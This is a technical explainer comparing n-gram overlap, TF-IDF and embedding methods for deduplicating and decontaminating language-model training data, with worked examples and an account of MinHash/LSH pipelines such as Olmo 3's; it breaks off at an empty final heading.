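# Near-duplicate removal in text datasets: n-gram overlap, TF-IDF cosine similarity and sentence embeddings compared

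## What counts as a near-duplicate

A near-duplicate is a text that repeats another with small changes. Builders of language model datasets remove near-duplicates for two purposes. Deduplication removes repeats within one dataset so that a model does not train on the same page many times. Decontamination removes training texts that repeat items from an evaluation set, the questions that developers keep out of training to measure what the finished model can do. A public evaluation set that many developers share is called a benchmark.

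Software finds near-duplicates by computing a similarity score for each candidate pair of documents, commonly with one of three methods. N-gram overlap measures how many runs of consecutive words or characters two texts share. TF-IDF cosine similarity compares word counts and gives rare words more weight. Sentence embeddings are vectors (lists of numbers) from a neural network that places texts with similar meaning close together. To use any of these scores, someone must first decide which pairs should count as near-duplicates, and a definition that suits deduplication is sometimes wrong for decontamination.

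### Repeats inside a training set

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) is still cited by later papers, though its datasets and models are small by today's standards. It searched four English datasets for passages of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur verbatim in more than one document, and for whole documents that nearly match. The second search found near-duplicates among 3% of the training documents in C4, a cleaned crawl of 360 million web pages, 13.6% in RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 0.4% in English Wikipedia. C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for repeats, but the RealNews filter compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so it could miss copies with different datelines. One 61-word sentence of wedding-decoration filler occurred 61,036 times in C4.

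Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, then measured the share of tokens that fell inside a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the original C4 and 0.19% and 0.14% for the deduplicated versions, which is the often-quoted tenfold drop. After a second pass, the gap narrowed to roughly sixfold for one version and ninefold for the other. The deduplicated models predicted new text no worse, and they trained on up to 19% less data. Lee and colleagues did not look for harm from deduplication, but they warned that a line crediting a source often recurs across documents, so a filter for repeated passages could delete the credit and keep the content.

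In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) compared how much exact copies and near-copies add to memorisation. They put artificial 100-token passages, together with altered copies, in the training data of four small models, then tested how reliably the models' output probabilities revealed which passages they had trained on. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Paraphrases written by other language models added 0.13 to 0.34 times as much, and the ones that kept more of the original word sequences added more. A copy with 15 random words in it, which is close to nonsense, added more than any paraphrase. For limiting memorisation, the copies to worry about therefore seem to be the ones that share wording, though the relative effects could differ in frontier models, because the team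 continued the training of existing models and did not train large ones from scratch.

Inexact copies are also common. In SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset already stripped of near-identical documents, Shilov and colleagues looked at passages with 1,000 exact copies. They estimated that each passage had about 3,000 more copies that differed from it by a number of edits no greater than a tenth of its length. Finding and removing such copies is called fuzzy deduplication, while exact deduplication removes only identical documents or fragments. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a system for datasets that keep growing, calls fuzzy deduplication the dominant way to clean text. It defines the target as "syntactic near-duplicates", meaning texts whose wording overlaps, so paraphrases are excluded.

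### Test questions in the training data

Lee and colleagues also found that 4.6% of the documents in C4's validation set, which developers hold back for testing, had a near-duplicate in the training set. In RealNews, 14.4% did. Scores on such documents overstate a model's ability. When the team tested Transformer-XL, a 2019 model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error on which lower is better) was 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in its training data and 23.6 on the rest.

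By November 2026 the same fault had turned up on a much larger scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, though none of those questions was in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. When leaked questions earned no credit, its average over the whole suite fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points under the same rule.

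Benchmark questions can leak into training data without bad faith. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists three routes: web pages that quote the questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the evaluation questions. The team scanned its own training data for any eight-token sequence shared with a benchmark and found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any source. Even this rate could matter, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, and a few thousand documents among billions could leak all of them. The team also notes that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

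### Kinds of relation between two texts

Builders rarely disagree about identical texts or unrelated ones. The trouble is in between, and it helps to have names for the cases:

- An exact copy repeats the text word for word, give or take spacing and capitals.
- A light edit changes a few words, the punctuation or the order, and leaves what the text states or asks as it was. A wire story under two datelines is a typical pair.
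- A paraphrase poses the same request or problem in different words. A translation is the extreme case.
- A changed instance keeps the template and alters the numbers or constraints, so that the answer is different.
- Related but distinct texts share a topic or a technique and nothing more.

The list is close to the six labels that human reviewers applied to pairs of maths problems in *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), an audit of removal rules. It sorts pairs by meaning, and the amount of changed text can suggest the opposite answer. A problem may become a different one when a single word changes, yet stay the same after a complete rewrite.

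Whether it is worth keeping several texts that share a template but differ in details depends on the material. Lee and colleagues show two near-duplicate advertisements for holiday flights from C4 that differ only in the countries, the airports, the starting month and the number of flights a week. Hardly anyone would miss the second advertisement. In a set of arithmetic problems, however, the details are the whole content, so problems that differ only in their numbers may be worth keeping.

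Near-duplicates are harder to identify among short texts. Lee and colleagues thought being thorough mattered more than the choice of technique, which is plausible for long web pages because 77% of the documents that their near-match search removed from C4 also contained a verbatim 50-token repeat. But in their dataset of single news sentences, 90% of the texts were under 50 tokens, so the verbatim search could not have flagged even identical ones.

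### Seven test prompts

A few short prompts illustrate the differences. P0 is a school problem like those in GSM8K, and P1 to P6 are variants of it. For deduplication, suppose that P0 is already in the training set and the variant is being considered for addition. For decontamination, suppose that P0 is a test question and the variant has been found in the training data. An exact copy of P0 should be removed in both cases. The last two columns give the judgment of a careful person with time to read both texts.

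| Prompt | Text | Answer | Relation to P0 | Deduplication | Decontamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Tom has 30 apples and buys 12 today. How many apples does Tom have now? | 42 | | | |
| P1 | Tom has 30 apples and gets 12 today. How many apples does Tom have now? | 42 | light edit | remove | remove |
| P2 | Tom has 30 apples and sells 12 today. How many apples does Tom have now? | 18 | changed instance | keep | keep |
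| P3 | Tom has 45 apples and buys 17 today. How many apples does Tom have now? | 62 | changed instance | keep | keep, but builders disagree |
| P4 | After starting with 30 apples, Tom gets another 12. What is his total? | 42 | paraphrase | remove, though keeping it does little harm | remove |
| P5 | How many apples does Tom have now? Tom has 30 apples and buys 12 today. | 42 | light edit (sentences swapped) | remove | remove |
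| P6 | A 1,000-word page that contains P0 word for word | | contains an exact copy | keep | remove |

P1 and P5 are easy. Each is the same problem with the same answer, and a second copy teaches nothing new.

P2 also differs from P0 by one word in fifteen, yet it belongs in the training set alongside P0, because a model can learn from the pair that the verb determines whether to add or subtract. P2 also does little to leak P0's answer. A near-copy like P2 may well strengthen a model's memory of the wording, as Shilov and colleagues would predict, but P2's answer is 18, which is wrong for P0.

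P4 restates P0, so it should be removed from a set where each problem should count only once. Keeping it does little harm, because paraphrases add only weakly to memorisation. Leaking P4 is more serious if P0 is a test question, because anyone who has seen P4 with its answer has seen the answer to P0.

Deduplication and decontamination differ most clearly on P6. For deduplication, P6 is a thousand-word page that quotes a fifteen-word problem, and deleting it would lose the other 985 words. (P0 is also far too short for a rule that removes verbatim repeats of 50 tokens.) For decontamination, the page contains the full test question, so the page, or at least the quotation, has to be removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a measure for this situation, which the Reflection team applied to the web-scale part of the data for its open-weight model Beam. The team measured the fraction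 of the test question's word sequences that occur in the training document, so that unrelated text around the question does not dilute the match.

Researchers disagree about P3. Xin counts the removal of a changed instance as a mistake. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training text a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, and P3 arguably meets that standard. NVIDIA's developers took a position between these two for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). They had an LLM judge read each candidate pair and label it "method leakage" if the problems differed only in surface details or numbers. They counted such pairs as contamination, but deleted the training text only if the judge also rated the unfair advantage at 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4. A judge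 seems unlikely to give a single addition that high a rating.

Whether to delete a variant depends on what makes the test question hard. *DVD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting what it calls variant contamination, gives an example with five real numbers that add up to 8 and whose squares add up to 16. The variant has new letters and new totals, 10 and 20. The new totals also change the problem, because they force all five numbers to equal 2, which the old ones do not. Still, if the difficulty lies in spotting the right inequality, a solved variant reveals it, and a strict builder has good reason to delete that variant. P3 has no comparable trick to reveal. A rule that removed every changed instance of P0 would strip the training data of simple addition problems, and the benchmark would then measure how a model performs without them.

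### Thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

A filter has to replace these judgements with a number. It gives each pair of texts a score, and if the score is at or above a threshold, it treats the pair as duplicates and deletes one of the texts. A false removal deletes a text that was not a duplicate, as a filter would by dropping P2. A missed duplicate is one that the filter leaves in place. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the filter flags. Suppose a dataset holds 80 duplicate pairs and a filter flags 50 pairs, of which 40 are real. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/80, or 50%. The other ten flagged pairs lead to false removals, and 40 duplicate pairs are missed. A lower threshold flags more pairs, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

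One training text may match several test questions, so Xin counts a deletion as a confirmed false removal only if reviewers rejected every match. A single real match is enough to justify removing the text.

In decontamination, a false removal usually loses one training text among millions, while a missed duplicate can inflate a published score. This is a reason to use a lower threshold against test questions than within the training set, as the Reflection team did for the later, post-training stage of Beam. It compared texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of seven-character sequences that two texts share divided by the number found in either. It required 0.95 between two training samples but only 0.80 between a training sample and an evaluation sample. The team notes that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can all score low on this measure, so even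 the lower threshold can miss them. P4 and P6 are cases of this kind.

*DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, compared embeddings after a first pass for shared wording. It deleted a training claim if its cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was at least 0.70 to another training claim, or at least 0.90 to a claim in the held-out test set. The lower threshold was meant to keep the training set varied. The stated reason for the higher one is that it preserves the distribution of the test set, which is puzzling because the rule deletes only training claims and so leaves the test set unchanged at any threshold. A better justification would be that 0.90 spares training claims that merely share a subject with a test claim. However, it also means that a paraphrase of a test claim can stay in the training data at a similarity that would have removed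 it as a repeat of another training claim.

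## N-gram overlap: matching shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. A program finds them by sliding a window of length n along the text one step at a time, so a text of w words has w − n + 1 word n-grams. Most scores count each distinct n-gram once, however often it repeats. P0, the problem about Tom's apples, has 15 words and therefore 13 word 3-grams. Without capitals and punctuation, the first two are "tom has 30" and "has 30 apples", and the last is "tom have now".

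N-gram overlap is the most common way to look for test questions in training data, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes to its simplicity and ease of use on very large datasets. Dataset builders use three methods to compare two texts' n-grams and decide whether the texts match, and these methods can give opposite answers for the same pair.

### Three ways to score the overlap

A single-match rule counts two texts as overlapping if they share one n-gram. *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known versions, both from OpenAI. For GPT-3, in 2020, the company made a clean version of each benchmark by dropping every test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data. For GPT-4, in 2023, it took three random 50-character pieces of each test item, or the whole item if it was shorter than 50 characters, and counted a match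 if any piece appeared in the training data. OpenAI used the matches to compare scores on clean and contaminated items. Many dataset builders now use the same kind of rule to delete training texts.

Containment is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. If E is the set of distinct n-grams in a test item and T is the set in a training text, then

C(E, T) = |E ∩ T| / |E|

where E ∩ T is the set of n-grams found in both and the bars mean "the number of". Text around a copied question enlarges only T, so it doesn't lower the score. The developers of PaLM, a Google model, counted a test item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training set. Those 8-grams could come from many documents, so an item made of stock phrases could count as contaminated although no single page contained it. The rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* avoids this.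 It removes a document only if that document alone contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences of one test item, a setting that the team chose after testing precision and recall.

Jaccard similarity treats the two texts alike:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A ∪ B is the set of n-grams found in either text. If a short text with *a* distinct n-grams is copied in full into a longer text with *b*, J is only *a*/*b*. Jaccard similarity is therefore suited to finding whole documents that nearly match. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, used word 3-grams with a threshold of 0.80 and removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents (10.6%).

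### Who still removes text on a single match

Single-match rules remain common in small and specialised projects. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), which built cybersecurity models, deleted any training sample that shared even one 13-gram with a benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied GPT-3's rule to 630 million rows of web text and deleted 0.13% of them. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, and *CIDR* (2026), on industrial source code, also required only one shared 13-gram.

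Several developers of larger open models have moved to graded scores, as in Beam's containment rule. The Allen Institute for AI wrote a tool called decon for its *Olmo 3* models (2025). Decon samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up in an index of test items. When it finds one, it extends the match to the left and right, and it stops considering a test item only after 11 misses, so a few inserted or altered words do not end the match. Short texts have to match more closely than long ones. The K2 team used decon for *K2-Horizon* with longer n-grams (eight tokens for questions instead of the default five) and more weight on rare n-grams, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or more.

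Some dataset builders use n-gram overlap as a first filter. *MeditronFO* (2026), a pipeline for clinical models, flags two texts that share at least one 8-gram, then aligns them token by token before removing anything.

The practices of large closed developers are harder to establish. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Only nine models had open training data or a usable account of the overlap between training and test data. The researchers did not grade the methods, which they called "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive".

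### What one changed word costs

The effect of a small edit on these scores follows from counting windows. Suppose a text has m distinct n-grams, and an editor replaces one word with a word that is new to the text. If the word is at least n − 1 words from either end, it lies in n windows. Those n n-grams disappear and n new ones take their place. The two versions then share m − n n-grams and have m + n between them, so

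J = (m − n) / (m + n)

When two texts differ by one replaced word in the interior, J reaches the 0.8 threshold only if m is at least 9n. A text with no repeated n-grams has m + n − 1 words, so it needs at least 10n − 1 words, which is 29 for 3-grams, 49 for 5-grams and 129 for 13-grams.

Many test questions are close to this limit. One GSM8K problem, about Janet, who sells duck eggs, has 52 words and 48 distinct 5-grams. Replacing one word gives a score of 43/53, or 0.81. Replacing a second word, far enough from the first to affect different 5-grams, gives 38/58, or 0.66.

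The same arithmetic applies to character sequences. Beam's later rule for pairs of training samples required a similarity of 0.95 on seven-character sequences. A text must have at least 279 characters to meet that threshold after one interior character is replaced. When texts are short, a threshold that high removes little besides exact copies.

Containment falls more slowly, to (m − n)/m after one edit. Under Beam's 30% rule for 13-grams, a question of 31 tokens or more still counts as a match after one token is replaced. But in a question of 25 tokens or fewer, every 13-gram contains the middle token, so changing it leaves no match, even under a rule that requires only one shared 13-gram. That single-match rule is much harder to evade in long texts, because a rewriter has to change at least one token in every stretch of 13.

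### Scores for the seven test prompts

The table compares each variant with P0 using word 3-grams, after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation. Containment is the share of P0's 13 3-grams that occur in the variant. The last column gives the longest run of words the two texts share, which determines whether they match under a single-match rule.

| Prompt | Relation to P0 | Shared 3-grams | Jaccard | Containment | Longest shared run |
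|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | light edit ("gets") | 10 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0.77 | 9 words |
| P2 | changed instance ("sells") | 10 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0.77 | 9 words |
| P3 | changed instance (new numbers) | 7 | 7/19 = 0.37 | 0.54 | 8 words |
| P4 | paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 words |
| P5 | light edit (sentences swapped) | 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0.85 | 8 words |
| P6 | long page that quotes P0 | 13 | 13/998 = 0.013 | 1 | 15 words |

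P1 and P2 have identical scores because each replaces the word "buys", and an n-gram score counts all new words as equally different. No threshold on this score can remove P1 and keep P2, which is what a builder wants. Beam's seven-character sequences barely help, giving 0.75 for P1 and 0.74 for P2, and the small gap exists only because "sells" has one more letter. Both scores are below the 0.80 that Beam required for a match with an evaluation sample.

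Swapping the two sentences, as in P5, affects fewer 3-grams than changing one word, because only the two that span the join between the sentences disappear. A filter with a 0.80 threshold would still keep P5 and every other variant in the table. P0 has only 15 words, and a text needs at least 29 for a 3-gram filter at that threshold to catch a copy with one changed word. P6 scores almost zero on Jaccard similarity and 1 on containment, so Jaccard similarity gives the right result for P6 in deduplication and containment gives the right result in decontamination.

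With a single-match rule, the variants flagged depend on n. Every run of 13 words in P0 includes "buys", so the 13-gram rule flags only P6. The 50-character rule also flags only P6, because P0 is 71 characters long and any 50 consecutive characters include the verb. An 8-word rule flags every variant except P4, so it catches P1 and P5 but also deletes P2.

Lowering n has another drawback for short questions, because their wording can occur in unrelated text by chance. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web corpora for 50-character pieces of test items and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its pieces turned up. One question in a common-sense benchmark begins "Where do you buy vegetables?", and those words also occur on a web page among unrelated sentences. Such matches made up 1% to 3.1% of the dirty items in the three corpora the team analysed. *Hubble* (2025)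 is a suite of models for studying memorisation. Its developers dropped very short test items that occurred verbatim in the training documents and kept the documents, because deleting every matching document risked losing too much data.

### Paraphrase and translation

P4 scores zero because it has only "30 apples" in common with P0. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed how much this could matter by having a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword test questions while keeping the meaning. Their version of the problem about Janet's ducks replaces "lay" with "produce" and "eats" with "consumes", and never shares more than four words in a row with the original.

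Yang and colleagues then measured how well a 10-gram filter could find altered questions from three subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, and from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The filter scored 0 on every altered set: MMLU questions reworded in English or translated into Chinese, and HumanEval tasks rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript.

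That zero is partly due to how the team made the questions. They checked each rewording with a detector, such as the n-gram filter, and asked for another version if the detector caught it. The result shows that a rewriter can evade the filter, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary paraphrases would.

In the other half of the experiment, which is harder to discount, training on the reworded questions raised the scores of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model, from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. The MMLU models were trained on the questions 16 times, which is far more exposure than an accidental leak would give. These models are long out of date, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* still cites the finding to explain why its developers check for paraphrases and translations as well as copies.

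N-gram filters also miss translated duplicates when nobody is trying to evade them. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a small model to detect harmful requests and later scanned its training data for test items. A Russian set of 4,417 attack prompts had 27.1% overlap with the training data, while the English version had 0.07%. The team warns that the low figure is not evidence that the English set is independent of the training data.

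*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* removed every row with a shared 13-gram, retrained a model and concluded that it "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". This follows for verbatim copies of 13 words or more, but the scan would have missed a reworded copy of a test item. *K2-Horizon* has a related limit. Of the 197,149 matches it removed, about 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, so most were close copies. It is unclear how much of this is due to the contamination and how much to the filter.

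### Shared templates and stock phrases

N-gram filters also flag texts that share only a format. Yang and colleagues give the example of two abstract algebra questions about different theorems that end with the same four options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, that is a run of 12 words, enough for a 10-gram match but not a 13-gram match. On unaltered test questions, the 10-gram filter scored 0.926 in abstract algebra and 0.816 in US history. If it caught all 100 exact copies in each subject, as it should have, those scores imply that it also flagged about 16 and 45 of the 100 unrelated pairs, respectively.

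Source code repeats many short phrases because programmers reuse the same constructions. A loop header like `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` has 14 tokens if each symbol counts as one. *CIDR* removed 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%) for sharing a 13-token window with a benchmark solution, and 380 of them matched a single task through a common PHP idiom for splitting a list. The developers judged that most of the removed files were not copied solutions, but they deleted them anyway because they preferred losing a few harmless files to missing a leak.

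N-gram matching can remove much more useful data when the training texts resemble the test items by design. Oblakov and colleagues first compared texts by character 4-grams, which removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows because sequences that short occur in almost any text in the same language. They switched to word 3-grams, but a strict near-match rule still deleted too many harmless Russian examples that they had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic. In a later audit of two Russian test sets, the only exact matches were three two-word greetings.

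One way to reduce false matches is to require a second sign that the texts are related. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this for writing prompts, which often share phrases such as the name of a genre or a required length. Its filter removed a prompt if it exactly matched a test prompt, or if the pair met an n-gram rule and also shared something specific, such as a quoted title, a named person or a source document. It removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. This design seems sensible for prompts built on templates, though the low count alone cannot show whether the filter missed anything.

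### Cutting and cleaning the text

Two teams can use the same n and get different results because they split or clean the text differently. A 13-token sequence is usually shorter than 13 words, since many words and numbers take up several tokens. Languages without spaces between words also require a choice of what counts as a unit. The textbook project *Beyond Rephrasing* counted each Chinese character as half a gram, so a 13-gram match in Chinese requires 26 matching characters.

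Cleaning the text, or normalisation, removes differences that do not matter, but which differences matter depends on the subject:

- **Numbers.** *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, normalised numbers before it compared five-word sequences. One way to do this is to replace every digit with the same symbol. For web pages that differ only in a date, that is helpful. But P3 would become an exact copy of P0, and a set of arithmetic problems could shrink to one problem per template.
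- **Punctuation.** Ovadia and colleagues put the text in lower case and deleted everything except letters and digits. This catches copies with different punctuation, but it also makes "x + 3" and "x − 3" identical.
- **Mathematical notation.** LaTeX, the markup language for mathematics, allows several spellings of the same formula. A half may appear as `\frac{1}{2}`, `\dfrac{1}{2}` or 1/2. Xin audited a pipeline that normalises LaTeX commands, spacing and capitals before it looks for exact matches, so that copied problems do not escape over their typesetting.

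Without such steps, trivial changes can break a match. Xu and colleagues ran a case-sensitive search for exact strings and acknowledge that small differences could make it miss a copied item. To avoid overlap in MMLU questions, Yang and colleagues changed the separators in large numbers and replaced abbreviations with full terms.

### Exact, cheap and easy to check

Despite these failures, n-gram overlap has the advantage of being reproducible. Once a builder has fixed n and the cleaning steps, a pair of documents gets the same score on every machine, and there is no neural network whose replacement would change the results. N-gram matching also takes little computing power. Xu and colleagues built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one computer without graphics processors, and the index took up 44% as much space as the text. Scoring every pair of documents by Jaccard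 similarity would take far more computation, so builders estimate the similarity from short signatures with a method called MinHash.

N-gram overlap ignores meaning, but this does less harm in deduplication than in decontamination, because the near-copies that add most to memorisation share their wording. N-gram scores detect those copies in long texts.

The score is also easy to audit because the shared text is the evidence for a match. The K2 team logged the file and line of every match and every line it removed, so anyone with the log can look up a deletion and judge whether it was a mistake.

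## Finding n-gram matches among billions of documents

Computing one Jaccard score is quick, but a collection of N documents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows with the square of the collection's size. *FOLD* compared every pair among 3 million web pages, about 4.5 trillion pairs. This took five days on a 32-core machine, even comparing short signatures instead of full texts. The web data for *Olmo 3* contained 12.7 billion documents after exact copies were removed. At the same speed, that machine would need about 245,000 years to compare every pair.

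Dataset builders avoid nearly all pairwise comparisons with two techniques from the late 1990s. MinHash replaces a document's n-grams with a short signature, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) picks out the few pairs worth comparing. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) describes the combination as by far the most popular way to deduplicate text for language models.

### MinHash signatures

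A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. To compute a MinHash value, a program hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest number.

The probability that two documents A and B have the same MinHash value, the smallest hash among their n-grams, equals their Jaccard similarity J. Consider the n-gram with the smallest hash in the two documents combined. If both documents contain it, it is the minimum for both, so their MinHash values agree. If only one contains it, that document has a smaller minimum than the other, so the values differ. Because the hashes look random, every n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest one. The chance that it is a shared n-gram is therefore |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is J. For example, P0 and P1 (Tom "buys" or "gets" 12 apples) share 10 of their 16 word 3-grams, so their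 MinHash values agree with probability 0.625.

One hash function gives only a yes or a no. Builders therefore use k different hash functions and store the k minimums as the document's signature. The fraction of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of J, with a standard error of

√(J(1 − J)/k)

For a Jaccard similarity of J = 0.8 and k = 128 hash functions, the standard error of the MinHash estimate is √(0.16/128), or 0.035, so about 95% of estimates fall between 0.73 and 0.87. Halving the error takes four times as many hash functions. Each signature contains 128 four-byte numbers and takes up 512 bytes, whether the document is a short note or a book.

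### Locality-sensitive hashing

Signatures make each comparison faster, but they leave the number of pairs unchanged. LSH reduces that number by cutting each signature into b bands of r values, or rows. For each band, the program puts documents with identical values into the same bucket. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share a bucket for at least one band, and the program compares only candidate pairs.

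The chance that two documents with Jaccard similarity s become candidates follows in a few steps:

1. Their signatures agree at any one position with probability s.
2. They agree on all r rows of a band with probability s^r.
3. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and they differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

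*SomaliWeb v1* used 16 bands of 4 rows. At s = 0.5, s^4 is 0.0625, and the chance is 1 − 0.9375^16, or about 0.64. At s = 0.8, s^4 is 0.4096, and the chance is 1 − 0.5904^16, or about 0.9998. (The paper itself gives 0.632 and 0.984, which do not follow from its formula.)

Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and more bands give real duplicates more chances to match. Projects balance the two very differently. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used only 8 bands. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), NVIDIA's collection of mathematical web pages, used bands of 13 rows. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for AI search agents, computed 511 hash values per document. The table applies the formula to these settings and to those of three other projects.

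| Project | Bands × rows | Chance at s = 0.5 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 × 4 | 64% | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 8 × 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| *RefinedGAW* | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | >99% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 1% | 41% | 90% | >99% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 20 × 13 | <1% | 18% | 68% | >99% |
| *CMASS* | 73 × 7 | 44% | >99% | >99% | >99% |

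A stated threshold of 0.8 is therefore not very informative by itself. The Nemotron-CC-Math and SomaliWeb developers both aimed at 0.8, but a pair with exactly that similarity had a 68% chance of becoming a candidate in one project and was nearly certain to become one in the other.

### Checking the candidates

Many candidates are not near-duplicates. P0 and P1 have a similarity of 0.625, well below 0.8, yet with 16 bands of 4 rows they would become a candidate pair 93% of the time. Pairs with middling similarity can easily outnumber true near-duplicates in a web corpus, so even a small chance of each becoming a candidate produces many false candidates. *RefinedGAW* reports a search for German academic pages that also occur in other corpora. Among sampled candidates that were not exact copies, only 19% to 67% reached an exact Jaccard similarity of 0.8, depending on the corpora.

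Careful builders therefore compute the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair from its n-grams, as the SomaliWeb, CMASS and Beam teams did. As *Beam Model Technical Report* notes, this check ensures that every accepted match meets the threshold, but it cannot recover pairs that LSH missed.

Other teams reduced computation by estimating similarities or comparing fewer pairs. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a pipeline for multilingual training data, treated two documents as duplicates if the similarity estimated from their 112-value signatures was above 0.8. With signatures of that length, a pair whose true similarity is 0.75 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the threshold. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a model for the energy industry, computed exact similarities but only against a random tenth of the documents in each bucket. Two near-copies could both stay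 in the data if neither was in that tenth and no other document linked them.

### The three passes behind Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI described in unusual detail how it deduplicated the web text for *Olmo 3*. It began with 38.7 billion English documents from 104 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, took between 2013 and the end of 2024.

To remove exact copies, the team computed a 128-bit hash of each document's text and kept one document per hash, first within each snapshot and then across all of them. This removed about two thirds of the collection and left 12.7 billion documents. In principle, MinHash would also catch these copies, because identical texts have identical signatures, but exact hashing takes much less computation. It misses copies that differ by even one byte, however. In ClimbMix, the training dataset that *CMASS* examines, two of the twenty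 largest groups of exact copies have the same visible text and differ by a single whitespace character. The SomaliWeb pipeline avoided this problem by converting text to lower case and collapsing whitespace before hashing.

To find near-copies, the team divided the 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each shard separately, with 5-grams of tokens and 26 bands of 11 rows. It linked any two documents that shared a bucket and collected linked documents into groups. It then checked the groups with 3-grams. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, it computed the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair. Larger groups have too many pairs for that, so it ran a stricter MinHash on them, with 200 bands of 31 rows. From each set of confirmed duplicates, it kept the page with the latest crawl date. This pass removed 24% of the documents according to the appendix (23% in the main text)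 and left 9.8 billion.

Searching with 5-grams and then checking with 3-grams can miss pairs that the check would accept. Suppose two 300-token pages differ in ten scattered tokens. Their similarity is 0.82 on 3-grams but only 0.71 on 5-grams, because a changed token affects more of the longer n-grams. The pair would pass a 3-gram check with a threshold of 0.8, but the 5-gram search has only a 46% chance of returning it as a candidate.

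Two different pages can still carry the same menu, cookie notice or footer. The team found such passages with suffix arrays. A suffix array lists every position in a collection of text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so identical passages end up next to each other. Working in 56 or 57 shards (the paper gives both numbers), the team marked every passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred at least twice, and aimed to keep at least one copy of each. It also removed short unique fragments enclosed by repeated passages if the repeats covered at least 80% of the whole stretch. This pass deleted 14% of the text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

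None of the three passes would find P6's quotation of P0, because the quotation is far shorter than 500 bytes. The team instead used decon, its decontamination tool, to search for test questions.

The Olmo team removed repeats this thoroughly so that it could choose later what to repeat. When it assembled the training mix, it included some of the highest-quality pages up to seven times.

### Errors that come with scale

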